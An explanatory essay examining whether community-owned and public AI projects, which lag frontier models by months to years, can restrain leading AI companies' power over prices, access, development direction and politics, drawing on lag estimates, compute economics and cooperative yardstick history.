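# Whether community-owned AI can check concentration of power if it never reaches the frontier

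## What is community-owned AI, and what would it mean for it to check power?

Community-owned AI means AI models or services that their users, workers or some other defined community control through votes or shared rules, instead of the usual investors. Most existing projects are small. They include a European cooperative that transcribes old handwriting and a club of subscribers who run a chat service together. Writers on the subject often group community-owned AI with public AI, which public institutions build or run as a service open to all.

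A few companies build the most capable systems and have most of the money. Rahman's *Is Another AI Possible?* puts industry's share of notable AI models at 90.2%, and private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion, against $5.3 billion of public spending. Advocates of community ownership, including Trebor Scholz, the New School professor who coined the term "platform cooperatives", hope that small projects can grow into a counterweight. But these projects run weaker AI, and may always do so. Whether they can restrain companies with stronger AI depends a good deal on what "owning" AI and "restraining" companies mean, and people in the debate use both terms loosely.

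### Weights, compute and the frontier

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running huge quantities of text or images through it and adjusting the weights to improve the output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without help from its maker. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips, but they cost money in different ways.

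A developer has to pay for training before the model serves any customers. Rahman cites estimates of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (2024). Inference costs, by contrast, rise with use. In *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den*, an account of founding a small AI cooperative, Schneider (2026) calls inference a commodity that needs no big upfront capital. He reports that he had a basic imitation of ChatGPT working within a day or two, using models that other organisations had already paid to train.

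The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, including any that a company has built but not released. Unreleased systems matter because a trailing project might match the best model on sale and still be well behind what the leading company uses in-house. The usual measure of this distance is the lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a given score and a trailing model matching it.

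### Four kinds of owner

Four quite different arrangements go under the name of alternative AI.

A member-owned cooperative belongs to people or institutions that buy a share and vote. READ-COOP, founded in Innsbruck in 2019, develops Transkribus, a platform that turns images of historical handwriting into text, and reinvests its profits. Terras, Anzinger and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence cooperative*, counted 227 members and 235,000 user accounts in October 2024, so the voting members are far fewer than the users, though some members are whole universities. They concede that READ-COOP may be an outlier, because European grants and university facilities supported it in its early years. Most of these researchers also sit on its board, and the paper's two peer reviewers, one of whom was Scholz, disagreed on whether to approve the paper.

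A commons is a resource that a community holds jointly under rules its members set. The best-known AI example is BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 176 billion weights. An open scientific collaboration called BigScience trained it on a supercomputer through a public grant and released it under a licence with conditions on use.

Public institutions answer to a government. Two Swiss federal universities, for instance, built the language model Apertus on public infrastructure. Users of a public system may have no more say in it than customers have in a company. Under the United States' National AI Research Resource, a plan for sharing compute among researchers, administrators decide who is eligible and how resources are allocated.

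Finally, some companies release open weights, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. Anyone may download such a model, and nobody can take the copy back. The company keeps everything else, including the decision whether to release the next model. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* describes different degrees of openness. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, along with the data and techniques behind them. Some Chinese developers publish weights but little about how they made them. In September 2026 the Abu Dhabi research institute IFM published six fully open models, with weights, training data, code and intermediate versions, so that outsiders can retrace the whole process.

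Ownership, openness and capability are therefore separate questions. Schneider's Inference Cooperative gives every member a vote, and the models it runs include open-weight ones from Chinese developers. The community owns the service but not those models. IFM's release is fully open, but downloading it doesn't give anyone a vote in the institute. An Indigenous community may collectively own and govern its language data while refusing outsiders access. Capability doesn't depend on the form of ownership either, at least within a niche, since Transkribus is still the market leader in its field by its own people's account. General-purpose models are different because making them capable takes more money than cooperatives usually have.

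### A map of the commons

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to sort these arrangements. It defines a commons-governed AI institution as one that pools some AI resource and lets a defined community decide, under its own rules, who may use it, who must contribute and who benefits. The definition draws on Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for showing that villages and fishing communities often manage shared resources well without private owners or the state. Ostrom distinguished a pasture that anyone may graze to ruin from one that a bounded community governs. Garrido-Merchán applies this distinction to AI. Published weights alone are open access, and they become a commons only when a community also governs the data, compute and documentation behind them.

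His taxonomy has two axes. One lists five layers that a community might hold in common: data, compute, models, knowledge (benchmarks, documentation and shared software) and energy. The other lists the eight features Ostrom found in lasting commons, including clear boundaries, a say in the rules for the people they bind, monitoring, and penalties that start small. The grid yields ten recurring types of institution.

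| Type of institution | Layers held in common | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Data | Beneficiaries of the trust |
| Data cooperative | Data | Members |
| Open dataset commons | Data, knowledge | The public |
| Indigenous data sovereignty | Data | The community |
| Federated learning consortium | Data, compute | Members |
| Public compute commons | Compute, energy | The public |
| Open-weight model collaboration | Compute, models, knowledge | The public |
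| Knowledge and free-software commons | Knowledge | The public |
| Energy cooperative | Energy, compute | Members and the grid |
| Public AI | All five | The public |

(A federated learning consortium trains a shared model while each participant keeps its own data at home.)

Only two of the ten types hold a model in common. Much of what people call community AI is community ownership of something other than the model. Garrido-Merchán argues that pooling only one layer makes an institution fragile, because whoever controls the other layers can enclose the result again. His example is open weights that were trained on undisclosed data and run on a company's compute, which leaves "the underlying concentration of power intact". He says that institutions that last combine several layers. He describes his scoring of the field as a map, not a measurement, so this claim rests more on reasoning about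 what each type lacks than on any record of which projects survived.

### What would count as a check

A check on power is anything that makes it harder or less advantageous for a powerful actor to act against the interests of others. Courts, strikes and rival suppliers are all checks. A check need not defeat the powerful actor or equal its strength, but it has to change something outside itself. A cooperative may benefit its members by giving them software they like, but it checks power only when some company or government faces a loss or limit it would otherwise have avoided.

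*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) distinguishes economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power, and traces how each moves between people, states, enterprises and AI systems, which it counts as a fourth actor. A simpler division, based on what the powerful party can do to others, is more useful for judging the claims people make for cooperatives. It gives four kinds of power.

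Power over prices is the ability to charge more, or impose worse terms, than competition would allow. A community or public alternative would check this power if customers of the leading companies paid less than they would have without it. A fall in prices alone wouldn't show this, because competition among the leading companies and from companies that release open weights could account for some or all of the fall.

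Power over access is the ability to cut somebody off. Community-owned AI checks this power if a person or institution that loses its supplier can continue its essential work using something that neither the supplier nor the government behind it can switch off. The replacement's own suppliers matter too, so a community chat service fails this test if it runs on the servers of the company its members fear.

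Access also gives the clearest picture of structural risk, which comes from how power, incentives and dependence are arranged rather than from one accident or misuse. Writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Scholz and Mark Esposito point to the International Criminal Court, which depended on Microsoft's infrastructure while the Trump administration was issuing threats. Even if Microsoft never withdrew anything, the court's officials would know that an American company, subject to American orders, runs systems they cannot work without, and they would have to weigh that when choosing whom to prosecute. This dependence does harm even without an outage or a wrongdoer. Structural risk also played a part in 2025, when an accidental fire in a South Korean data centre destroyed public records that had been deliberately kept in one place.

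Power over the direction of development is the ability to decide what kinds of AI exist. In *Beyond Ethical AI*, Villela attributes this power to Amazon, Microsoft and Google in cloud computing, Nvidia in chips, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in models. She argues that their priorities of scale and revenue crowd out systems built for public value. Community-owned AI would show signs of checking this power if the leading companies built, or declined to build, something because an alternative existed, or if a large share of use moved to systems with different aims. An extra model for a neglected language is worth having, but it passes this test only if it changes what the large developers do or what large numbers of people rely on.

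Power over politics and force covers influence on elections and lawmaking, as well as surveillance, policing and war. Villela notes that companies that dominate the infrastructure can shape the policy and regulation meant to govern them. A successful check would make it harder for a company or government with superior AI to override opponents, escape the law or coerce a population. This is the most demanding of the tests, and lower prices are little evidence of passing it. Cheaper chat subscriptions, for example, wouldn't make a government more cautious about using AI to pick military targets.

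### The case for owning every layer, and its doubters

Scholz and Esposito argue that a few companies control AI's hardware, cloud services, models, labour and applications as one integrated system, which they call the extraction stack, and that the people who depend on it have no democratic say in it. In their view, ethical guidelines can't correct this because ownership and supply chains set the incentives, and the guidelines have "no power to override the system's underlying logic". Regulation helps but isn't enough, and an alternative that rents its servers and models from the same companies is bound by their terms. They conclude that workers, communities, cooperatives and public institutions must take over the infrastructure themselves, layer by layer, in what they call the solidarity stack.

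They offer examples at each level. Hostsharing, a German cooperative, pools its members' resources to run servers. The patients who own MIDATA, a Swiss health-data platform, decide whether researchers may use their records. In Kenya, a former content moderator helped start Gamayyar, a cooperative of moderators, data labellers and engineers, which is exploring whether its members could develop locally grounded models. Shared protocols would connect the different parts. OpenCourier, for delivery cooperatives, combines a directory of platforms, a common language that lets couriers communicate with any of them, and an open way of handling orders. The plan doesn't include reaching the frontier. Hypha's *The Other AI* quotes Scholz's list of what the stack would connect, and the models on it are "small LLMs".

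Scholz and Esposito, who advocate community-owned AI, call the coordination it needs a "formidable challenge". They admit that the International Cooperative Alliance, despite its roughly one billion members, exists to represent cooperatives and not to operate shared computers. They also say that 1.2 million workers in 53 countries are already building the stack. But in the keynote that became the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *The Solidarity Stack*, Scholz describes the same number as working in the cooperative digital economy, which includes drivers and couriers. He calls it "a drop in the ocean" compared with some 435 million online workers worldwide, of whom it is under 0.3%. The stack includes cooperative mines and data centres, but neither text names a cooperative that makes chips, and Scholz says in the keynote that even a European public stack would still depend on Nvidia's.

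The most important sceptics here, including Scholz, support the cooperative movement. In *Cooperative AI?*, Scholz and Tortorici write that cooperatives alone "will not dismantle platform capitalism", and that AI's resource demands effectively exclude them. They take seriously the political theorist Jodi Dean, who considers cooperatives no threat to capital ("Goldman Sachs doesn't care if you raise chickens"), and the geographer David Harvey, who argues that local institutions cannot reach far enough to change a global system. They also worry about the effects of growth, because Mondragon, the Basque network that admirers usually cite as proof that cooperatives can be large, became a multinational with most of its workforce outside the cooperative structure. Cooperatives have little influence on the dominant companies unless they grow, and growth may make them resemble those companies.

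They propose hybrid ownership, in which public institutions, cooperatives and social movements share control, and public money covers what members can't afford. They also claim that existing cooperatives can be a modest check, because slightly better pay and more say at work can push ordinary firms to adapt or lose staff. Villela is more doubtful about what ownership alone can change. She writes that alternatives remain "materially dependent on the structures they aim to challenge", and that a change of owner may do little if the surrounding finance and infrastructure stay the same. Her research is in progress and based on interviews, and she calls her observations provisional.

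Rahman takes a more hopeful line, that "scale is not destiny", and supports it with tribal internet networks and the municipal broadband of Chattanooga, Tennessee. The comparison is weaker than it looks. A town's broadband is no less useful because a richer town has a faster one, whereas an AI model may lose much of its worth, for some purposes, when somebody else has a better one. (Rahman doesn't rest everything on small projects either, and asks for antitrust action and public investment too.)

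The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest, since neither thinks a cooperative will out-build Google. They differ over whether joining the pieces would take away the companies' leverage while some layers stay in corporate hands, and the answer probably differs among the four kinds of power. A cooperative that owns its servers and has a copy of the weights could keep running the model for its members if every large supplier turned hostile, at least until the machines wore out, but it could not use those servers to train a rival to next year's frontier model.

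## How far behind the frontier are these projects, and why?

On general benchmarks (standard tests), the best open-weight models, which are made by companies, are roughly three to six months behind the best models on sale. Public and nonprofit projects that train their own models are much further behind, by something like two years where published scores allow a guess. A community group that wants a nearly current model therefore has to use one that a company chose to publish.

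### Counting the days

A trailing model's lag on a set of tests is the number of days between the date a proprietary model available to customers first scored at least as high and the date the trailing model's weights became public.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this method to releases since May 2024. He used the Progress Index, a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that allows comparisons between models of different years. When he wrote on 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its score of 337 matched that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days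 behind on release and 177 days behind two days later.

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a new release cuts it, so it is shortest on release day. Raschka's earlier cases show no steady trend. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, instead averages the lag over time. In May 2026, its researchers Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, but the one-month change could be mostly noise because the error margins are wide. For example, Epoch scores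 Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 (range 148 to 159) and GPT-5.5 at 158.2 (range 155 to 166), so the two ranges overlap.

The gap looks larger on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's better-known measure. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub author yaroslavvb (2026), listed scores of 51 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and 60 for Claude Fable 5, then the leader. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores from late in the year of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap had doubled from 9 points to 18.

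### Why the estimates disagree

Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index between those two readings. In September it added more private test sets "to prevent gaming", and on 27 October it launched a version in which private datasets made up the majority for the first time (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Training a model on public test questions, or on close copies of them, raises its score without making it much better at anything else. If trailing developers rely on this more than the leaders do, private questions will widen the measured gap.

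The two readings can't prove that this happened, because Anthropic also released a stronger model in the meantime. In his notes on the index, Raschka warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. The drop in the best open-weight score from 51 to 47 doesn't mean that open models got worse.

A gap in points and a lag in time also measure different things. GLM-5.2 was 9 points behind the leader in June, but its score equalled that of GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months before. As yaroslavvb notes, the lag describes a level that somebody has already matched, and the absolute frontier is beyond that level. When a leader jumps ahead, the gap in points widens immediately, but the lag doesn't show how long the jump takes to match until a trailing model has matched it.

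In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) find that the time open models take to catch up with closed ones has halved with each era of language models. They identify three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and the present one of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. They chose tests for each era and measured how long open models took to match its first closed model. They distrust any single scale that runs for years, because every benchmark suits the models of its time and stops being useful once they master it. In their account, a leading lab makes a discovery and pulls ahead, the others work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next discovery.

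Three eras are a small sample, and the researchers admit they chose benchmarks partly by personal taste. But their result is compatible with Epoch's finding that the average gap has widened slightly. Followers may copy each breakthrough faster than the last and still be no closer overall, if breakthroughs also come more often.

The kind of task matters too. On an Epoch test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, open-weight models trailed by about seven months. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, reports that many businesses want to switch to open models but find them too weak on tasks unlike those they trained on. Three to six months is a fair reading for general benchmarks, and buyers with unusual work should expect more. (All these figures leave out models that the leading companies have built but not released.)

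### Whose models are they?

Moonshot, Amazon, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba are all companies, and none of their models is community-owned, so the lag of a few months is between companies. Figures for fully open models from public and nonprofit developers are much harder to find.

Apertus, the Swiss public model, reached version 1.5 in July 2026. Its developers claim in the model card for *Apertus 1.5* that it performs comparably to other models of similar size (8 billion and 70 billion weights). The Swiss AI Initiative, which runs the project, likewise calls it competitive with top open models "at an equivalent scale". Models of that size are still far behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, one of the leading open models small enough to run on a personal machine, scores 20 on the Intelligence Index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Imanol Schlag, who leads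 Apertus together with Martin Jaggi, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

In March 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, released Olmo 2 32B, which Ai2 (2025) describes as the first fully open model to outperform OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. The lag was longer than the eight months since GPT-4o mini's release, because GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model well below OpenAI's best. Ai2's comparison doesn't include GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Olmo 2 probably fell short of GPT-4. If so, GPT-4 was the first proprietary model to pass Olmo's level, and the lag was about two years.

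Later scores also put OLMo 2 32B behind the frontier. Design for Online's *OLMo 2 32B* (2026) repeats an Artificial Analysis score of 10.6 for the model in May 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 a month later, though the two figures may come from different versions of the index. The same source gives OLMo 2 32B 32.8% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four answer choices per question, on which guessing would average 25%. Artificial Analysis dropped that test from its index in September because the leading models had saturated it.

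Ai2 has since released better models. Its flagship at the end of 2025, Olmo 3 32B Think, ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, which grades how much a developer discloses about a model and how freely others may use it. But Artificial Analysis lists no intelligence score for the updated Olmo 3.1 32B Think, so outsiders can't use the company's intelligence index to measure how many months the model trails the frontier. Missing scores are common, as only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's catalogue in early November 2026 had a total score on the index's new version.

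Some developers train models over the internet to avoid needing one large data centre. Prime Intellect and its partners did this with INTELLECT-1, released in November 2024. Epoch scores it at 100.4, below the 112.9 of a GPT-3.5 Turbo version that OpenAI had released 17 months earlier, so it was more than 17 months behind the frontier. Because INTELLECT-1 was an early attempt, its score is weak evidence of what training over the internet could achieve by late 2026.

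These cases together suggest a lag of about two years for fully open models, though the estimate could easily be off by a year. It is also based on the Intelligence Index, which mainly tests English text, and some of the projects have other goals. Apertus's developers, for example, trained it on more than 1,000 languages.

### Money, machines, users and people

These projects have far less money than the largest technology companies. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip company Nvidia awarded Ai2 a combined $152 million, which Ai2's *NSF OMAI* describes as support for a national fully open AI ecosystem. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware report that year. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of Ai2's award in less than two hours. The comparison is loose, since their spending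 pays for data centres that also serve customers and do work unrelated to AI. But Ai2's award, which also has to cover its researchers' pay, is less than the estimated $170 million that Rahman cites for training Llama 3.1-405B alone. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure has quadrupled since GPT-4's release.

Most of the money goes to compute. The table lists Epoch's estimates of the number of arithmetic operations used to train four models, and the models' scores on Epoch's index.

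| Model | Released | Training operations | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect and partners) | November 2024 | 6.0 × 10²² | 100 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

GPT-4 took 350 times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, though it is 20 months older. Public supercomputers are a better base than scattered machines, but they also limit how large a model can be. According to the Swiss newspaper Blick, Schlag told an audience in Zurich that Apertus 2.0, due in 2027, will be the largest model his team can train on its own infrastructure. Training is already under way on thousands of graphics chips at the Alps supercomputer in Lugano. A company in the same position could rent or build more computing capacity.

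The leading companies also have the advantage of millions of users, whose questions, corrections and complaints show developers where a model fails. Apertus lacks this feedback, but Blick describes an attempt to collect it. Since September the Swiss firm Proton has offered Apertus 1.5 in its chat assistant Lumo, and users who expressly agree can share their anonymised conversations with the research team. Asking for consent is presumably slower than collecting data by default, but it suits the project's principles better.

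Interconnects also cites talent and integration as reasons for the gap. In its account, the leading labs sell a model together with the software around it and the machines that serve it, all tuned to work together. Open models have to work on many different companies' systems, so their developers can't tune them to any one. Benchmark scores may miss the resulting gap, because a model with the same score can still be a worse product.

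### Cheaper training helps everyone at once

Training an AI model to any given standard keeps getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) cites an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the paper also explains why a small developer may not be able to catch up by waiting for costs to fall.

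In their model, the price of hardware determines how much compute a dollar buys, and the efficiency of algorithms determines how much performance that compute yields. Together these make up what they call compute efficiency. When it improves, training a model to a fixed level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A fixed budget also buys a better model (the performance effect), which benefits everyone, including whoever spends most.

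An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that the computation per dollar from machine learning chips doubles about every two years, and that better algorithms halve the compute needed for image classification every nine months. At those rates, a dollar buys about 3.6 times as much effective compute after one year and about 13 times as much after two, which the example rounds to ten. Suppose that each tenfold rise in effective compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and that three developers keep their spending constant.

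| | Leader, $1 billion | Second company, $100 million | Community project, $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| After 2 years | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| After 4 years | 110 | 100 | 90 |

Let 90 be the score at which a model can do some valuable job. The cost of reaching it falls from $1 billion to $100 million and then to $10 million, and after four years the community project can do the job too. That is the access effect. Over the same four years the performance effect takes the leader from 90 to 110, so the community project is still 20 points behind, and its lag is still four years. In this example the rule is

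lag = 2 years × log₁₀ (leader's spending ÷ trailing project's spending),

so every tenfold difference in spending costs two years. Faster progress in efficiency would shorten the lag, but the project would never overtake.

The example uses three simplifying assumptions from Pilz and colleagues, and each one matters here. The first is that spending stays constant. Suppose instead that the leader raises its budget to $10 billion by the fourth year and scores 120. The community project still reaches 90 that year, so the lag measured Raschka's way is still four years. But the project won't reach 120 until the tenth year, six years after the leader. The measured lag wouldn't reflect the leader's new advantage for a long time.

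They also assume that everybody gets efficiency improvements at the same time. If the leader kept its better methods secret for a year, the project's lag would be a year longer.

The remaining assumption is that developers use only models they have trained themselves. If the second company instead publishes its weights after two years, the community project gets a model scoring 90 two years sooner than it could have trained one, and pays only to run it. This is roughly how Schneider's Inference Cooperative works, and it explains why community services can be much closer to the frontier than community-trained models, although the second company decides how close they are.

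Trailing models are most useful on tasks with what Pilz and colleagues call performance ceilings, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so extra spending on that problem gained the leaders little while others caught up. Historical handwriting is harder, but it is the kind of bounded task on which a cooperative such as READ-COOP can keep up. A lag matters more when a capability appears suddenly at a certain level of compute, because only the largest spenders have it at first, and they may briefly have a monopoly. Trailing models are least useful in contests such as financial trading or a lawsuit, where an opponent's better model directly reduces the value of one's own and even a slight lead can be worth a great deal.

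### Learning from the leaders

The actual lag between Moonshot and OpenAI is much shorter than these rates would predict. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the training compute. If the compute needed halved every nine months, an elevenfold saving would take more than two and a half years. Part of the difference may be error, since Epoch labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and methods for language models may improve faster than methods for classifying images. The lag may also be shorter because followers don't have to discover everything for themselves.

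Cloutier and colleagues describe rival labs reverse-engineering each new advance, and conclude that nothing stays secret forever, especially given distillation. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so it gets examples of good work without paying for the research behind them. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese labs owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of the leading ones deny it. Nobody outside the labs knows how much of the short lag distillation explains.

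In autumn 2026 the sources of help became harder to use. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October. Leading companies also obscure their models' chains of thought, the step-by-step working produced before an answer. This working is valuable for training an imitator. Tom's Hardware relays a report by The Information that DeepSeek is now struggling with such barriers. Interconnects expects the leaders to go further by releasing their best models later to outside developers, partly to prevent distillation.

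Chips became scarcer for Chinese labs at about the same time. The US Department of Commerce tightened the rules on renting advanced Nvidia hardware in data centres elsewhere in Asia, which the labs had been doing. Zhipu postponed releases because it had less access to chips, according to Reuters, cited by Tom's Hardware, though Bloomberg found unused capacity in the region. DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei's chips, but they are far behind. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200 when running models.

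Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag of Chinese models could grow to as much as nine months, from three to six. Raschka's figure of 93 days neither confirms nor refutes this forecast, because it is measured from published models, which won't show the effect of scarcer chips until the next generation comes out or fails to appear.

This dependence weakens any check that relies on the short lag. The leading companies can lengthen the lag by guarding their models' outputs, and the US government can do so by restricting chips. A community group that runs Chinese open-weight models has no say in either decision, or in whether developers keep publishing their weights. Alibaba has kept the weights of its larger Qwen 4 model private. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch lists its Muse Spark as available only through Meta's own service.

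These decisions can cut off a cooperative's supply of better models, though it can keep using the ones it has already downloaded. The loss matters little for tasks its current models already do nearly as well as possible, but it matters a great deal if the cooperative has to match what its opponents or competitors can buy.

Fully open projects are less exposed. The Apertus team trains on a supercomputer in Switzerland using only fully open data, so it should matter little to the team if San Francisco labs tighten their defences against distillation, and it doesn't need a Chinese company to publish anything. Ai2 is opening up its methods as well as its models. In October it released Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each request. For now a community has to choose between two kinds of model. One is months behind the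 frontier, and its successors depend on companies and governments the community can't influence. The other is perhaps two years behind, and its makers depend on public money and on chips. Even these makers have limited independence, since Nvidia is one of the two funders of Ai2's $152 million award.

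## Does a weaker but cheaper model limit what the leading firms can charge?

A cheaper model limits what a leading company can charge for work that the cheaper model does nearly as well, provided customers can switch. Prices for ordinary AI work have fallen very fast, and companies that publish their models' weights have probably helped push them down. There is much weaker evidence that cheaper models limit the price of the best models, and almost none that community-owned projects have moved any price so far.

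### The most a leader can charge

Economists usually study this kind of competition through a single buyer, who chooses between a better, dearer product and a worse, cheaper one. Let v be the amount the buyer would pay for one more point of quality. The buyer stays with the leader only if

leader's price − alternative's price ≤ v × (leader's quality − alternative's quality).

The most the leader can charge is therefore the alternative's price plus v times the quality gap. For example, suppose v is $5 a month for a translator, the leader's model scores 10, and an alternative that costs $1 a month scores 8. Without the alternative, the translator would pay up to $50 a month for the leader's model. With it, the limit is $1 + $5 × 2 = $11. The translator could save up to $39 a month without ever using the cheaper model, because the leader would lose the sale by charging more than $11.

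Most of that $11 comes from the quality gap. If the alternative were free, the limit would fall only to $10, but if the leader improved its model to 12 points, the limit would rise to $21. A project that stays the same number of months behind can therefore become less able to limit prices, if each new frontier model improves by more than the last. Switching costs also raise the limit. If moving to the alternative cost the translator the equivalent of $6 a month in lost time and rewritten software, the leader could charge $17.

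When a customer has several alternatives, only the one that sets the lowest limit on the leader's price matters. A free community-trained model that scores 5 would limit the leader to $25 if it were the only alternative. But if a translator can already get the 8-point model for $1, the leader can charge at most $11, and the community model doesn't lower that limit.

### When the limit fails

The formula treats quality as a smooth scale, but many jobs require a minimum quality. If a bank wants a model to find subtle flaws in its software and the weaker model always misses them, the weaker model is useless for that job at any price. The leader can then charge up to what the job is worth to the bank, unless another frontier company offers to do it for less.

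A cheaper rival can even push some prices up. Suppose a leader sells one model at one price to 100 customers. Eighty have simple work and would pay up to $20 each, and twenty have hard work and would pay up to $60. Ignoring the cost of serving customers, the leader charges $20, because selling to everyone at that price brings in $2,000, while selling only to the twenty at $60 would bring in $1,200. Then a rival offers a model for $1 that does the simple work almost as well but can't do the hard work. Customers with simple work will now pay the leader no more than, say, $5. Selling to everyone at that price would bring in only $500, so the leader raises its price to $60 and sells only to the twenty. The other eighty switch to the rival and pay $1. The leader takes in $800 less than before, so the rival has restrained it in one sense, but the customers with hard work now pay three times as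 much.

Something like this has happened with medicines. In *Generic Entry and the Pricing of Pharmaceuticals* (1997), the economists Richard Frank and David Salkever studied 32 drugs that lost patent protection in the 1980s. Generic prices dropped steeply, but brand-name prices rose, because patients and doctors who cared about price had moved to the generics and left the brands with customers who cared less. Brand-name prices don't always rise, though. Caves, Whinston and Hurwitz (1991) found that they fell slightly in a similar sample of 30 drugs.

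AI companies don't have to choose between the two groups of customers, because they sell several models at once. Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, makes this point in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Taboga notes that Anthropic sells four grades of Claude and OpenAI sells three grades of GPT, so a rival that matches one of them doesn't displace the whole range. A company can cut the price of its small model to keep customers with simple work and leave the price of its best model alone.

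A leader may also adjust its price before a rival arrives. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse a leader selling to a firm that builds an application and could later switch to a rival's model. The firm gets better at using the leader's model with practice, and some of that skill won't transfer. If practice matters a lot, the leader charges a low fee at first so that the firm builds up experience and stays, but if it matters little, the leader charges a high fee while it can and lets the firm leave. They also find that a small public subsidy for using AI can backfire, because the leader sometimes raises its fee by more than the subsidy. The analysis is theoretical and untested, but it suggests that governments should be careful about subsidising the use of leading companies' models to widen access.

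### Cooperatives as a measuring stick

In the 1940s the American agricultural economist Edwin Nourse argued that farmers' cooperatives should serve enough of a market to keep private firms competitive, but didn't need to grow beyond that. Because a cooperative sells at cost, farmers can see roughly what a service should cost, and can leave a private firm that charges much more. Economists call such a supplier a competitive yardstick.

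Franklin Roosevelt called public electricity a "yardstick" for private rates in his 1932 presidential campaign. The next year Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that built dams and sold their power. It first charged households 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 50 each month and less after that, while the average American household paid about 5.5 cents. Private utilities nearby cut their rates in the following years, though rates were falling across the country anyway. The utilities complained that the comparison was unfair, since the Authority had cheap capital and a lighter tax burden, and assigned part of the cost of its dams to flood control and navigation. That is a good objection to using its rate to measure what a private company ought to charge, but a weaker one to the claim that the rate limited private prices, because a town that could buy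 subsidised power had no reason to pay more for private power.

In *The Competitive Role of Credit Unions in Small Local Financial Services Markets* (2001), Robert Feinberg compared interest rates on new-car loans and unsecured personal loans in small American markets between 1992 and 1997. He found lower rates where credit unions, which are savings and loan cooperatives owned by their depositors, had a larger share of the market. Anyone who borrows from a bank in such a place benefits without joining a credit union. The study's weakness is that places with strong credit unions may differ from others in ways that also lower rates.

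Dairy cooperatives buy milk from farmers, so a yardstick effect should raise the price farmers receive. Hanisch, Rommel and Müller (2013), in *The Cooperative Yardstick Revisited*, followed milk prices in European countries over several years and found that farmers were paid more where cooperatives handled a larger share of the milk. But national prices include what cooperatives pay their own members, so part of the difference may come from cooperatives' own higher prices rather than from private dairies matching them.

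Electricity, milk and credit are practically the same whoever sells them, so the quality gap in the formula is close to zero and other firms can charge little more than the yardstick's price. AI models differ a great deal in quality, so a cooperative that sells a weaker model at cost has much less influence on rivals' prices than a credit union that lends at cost.

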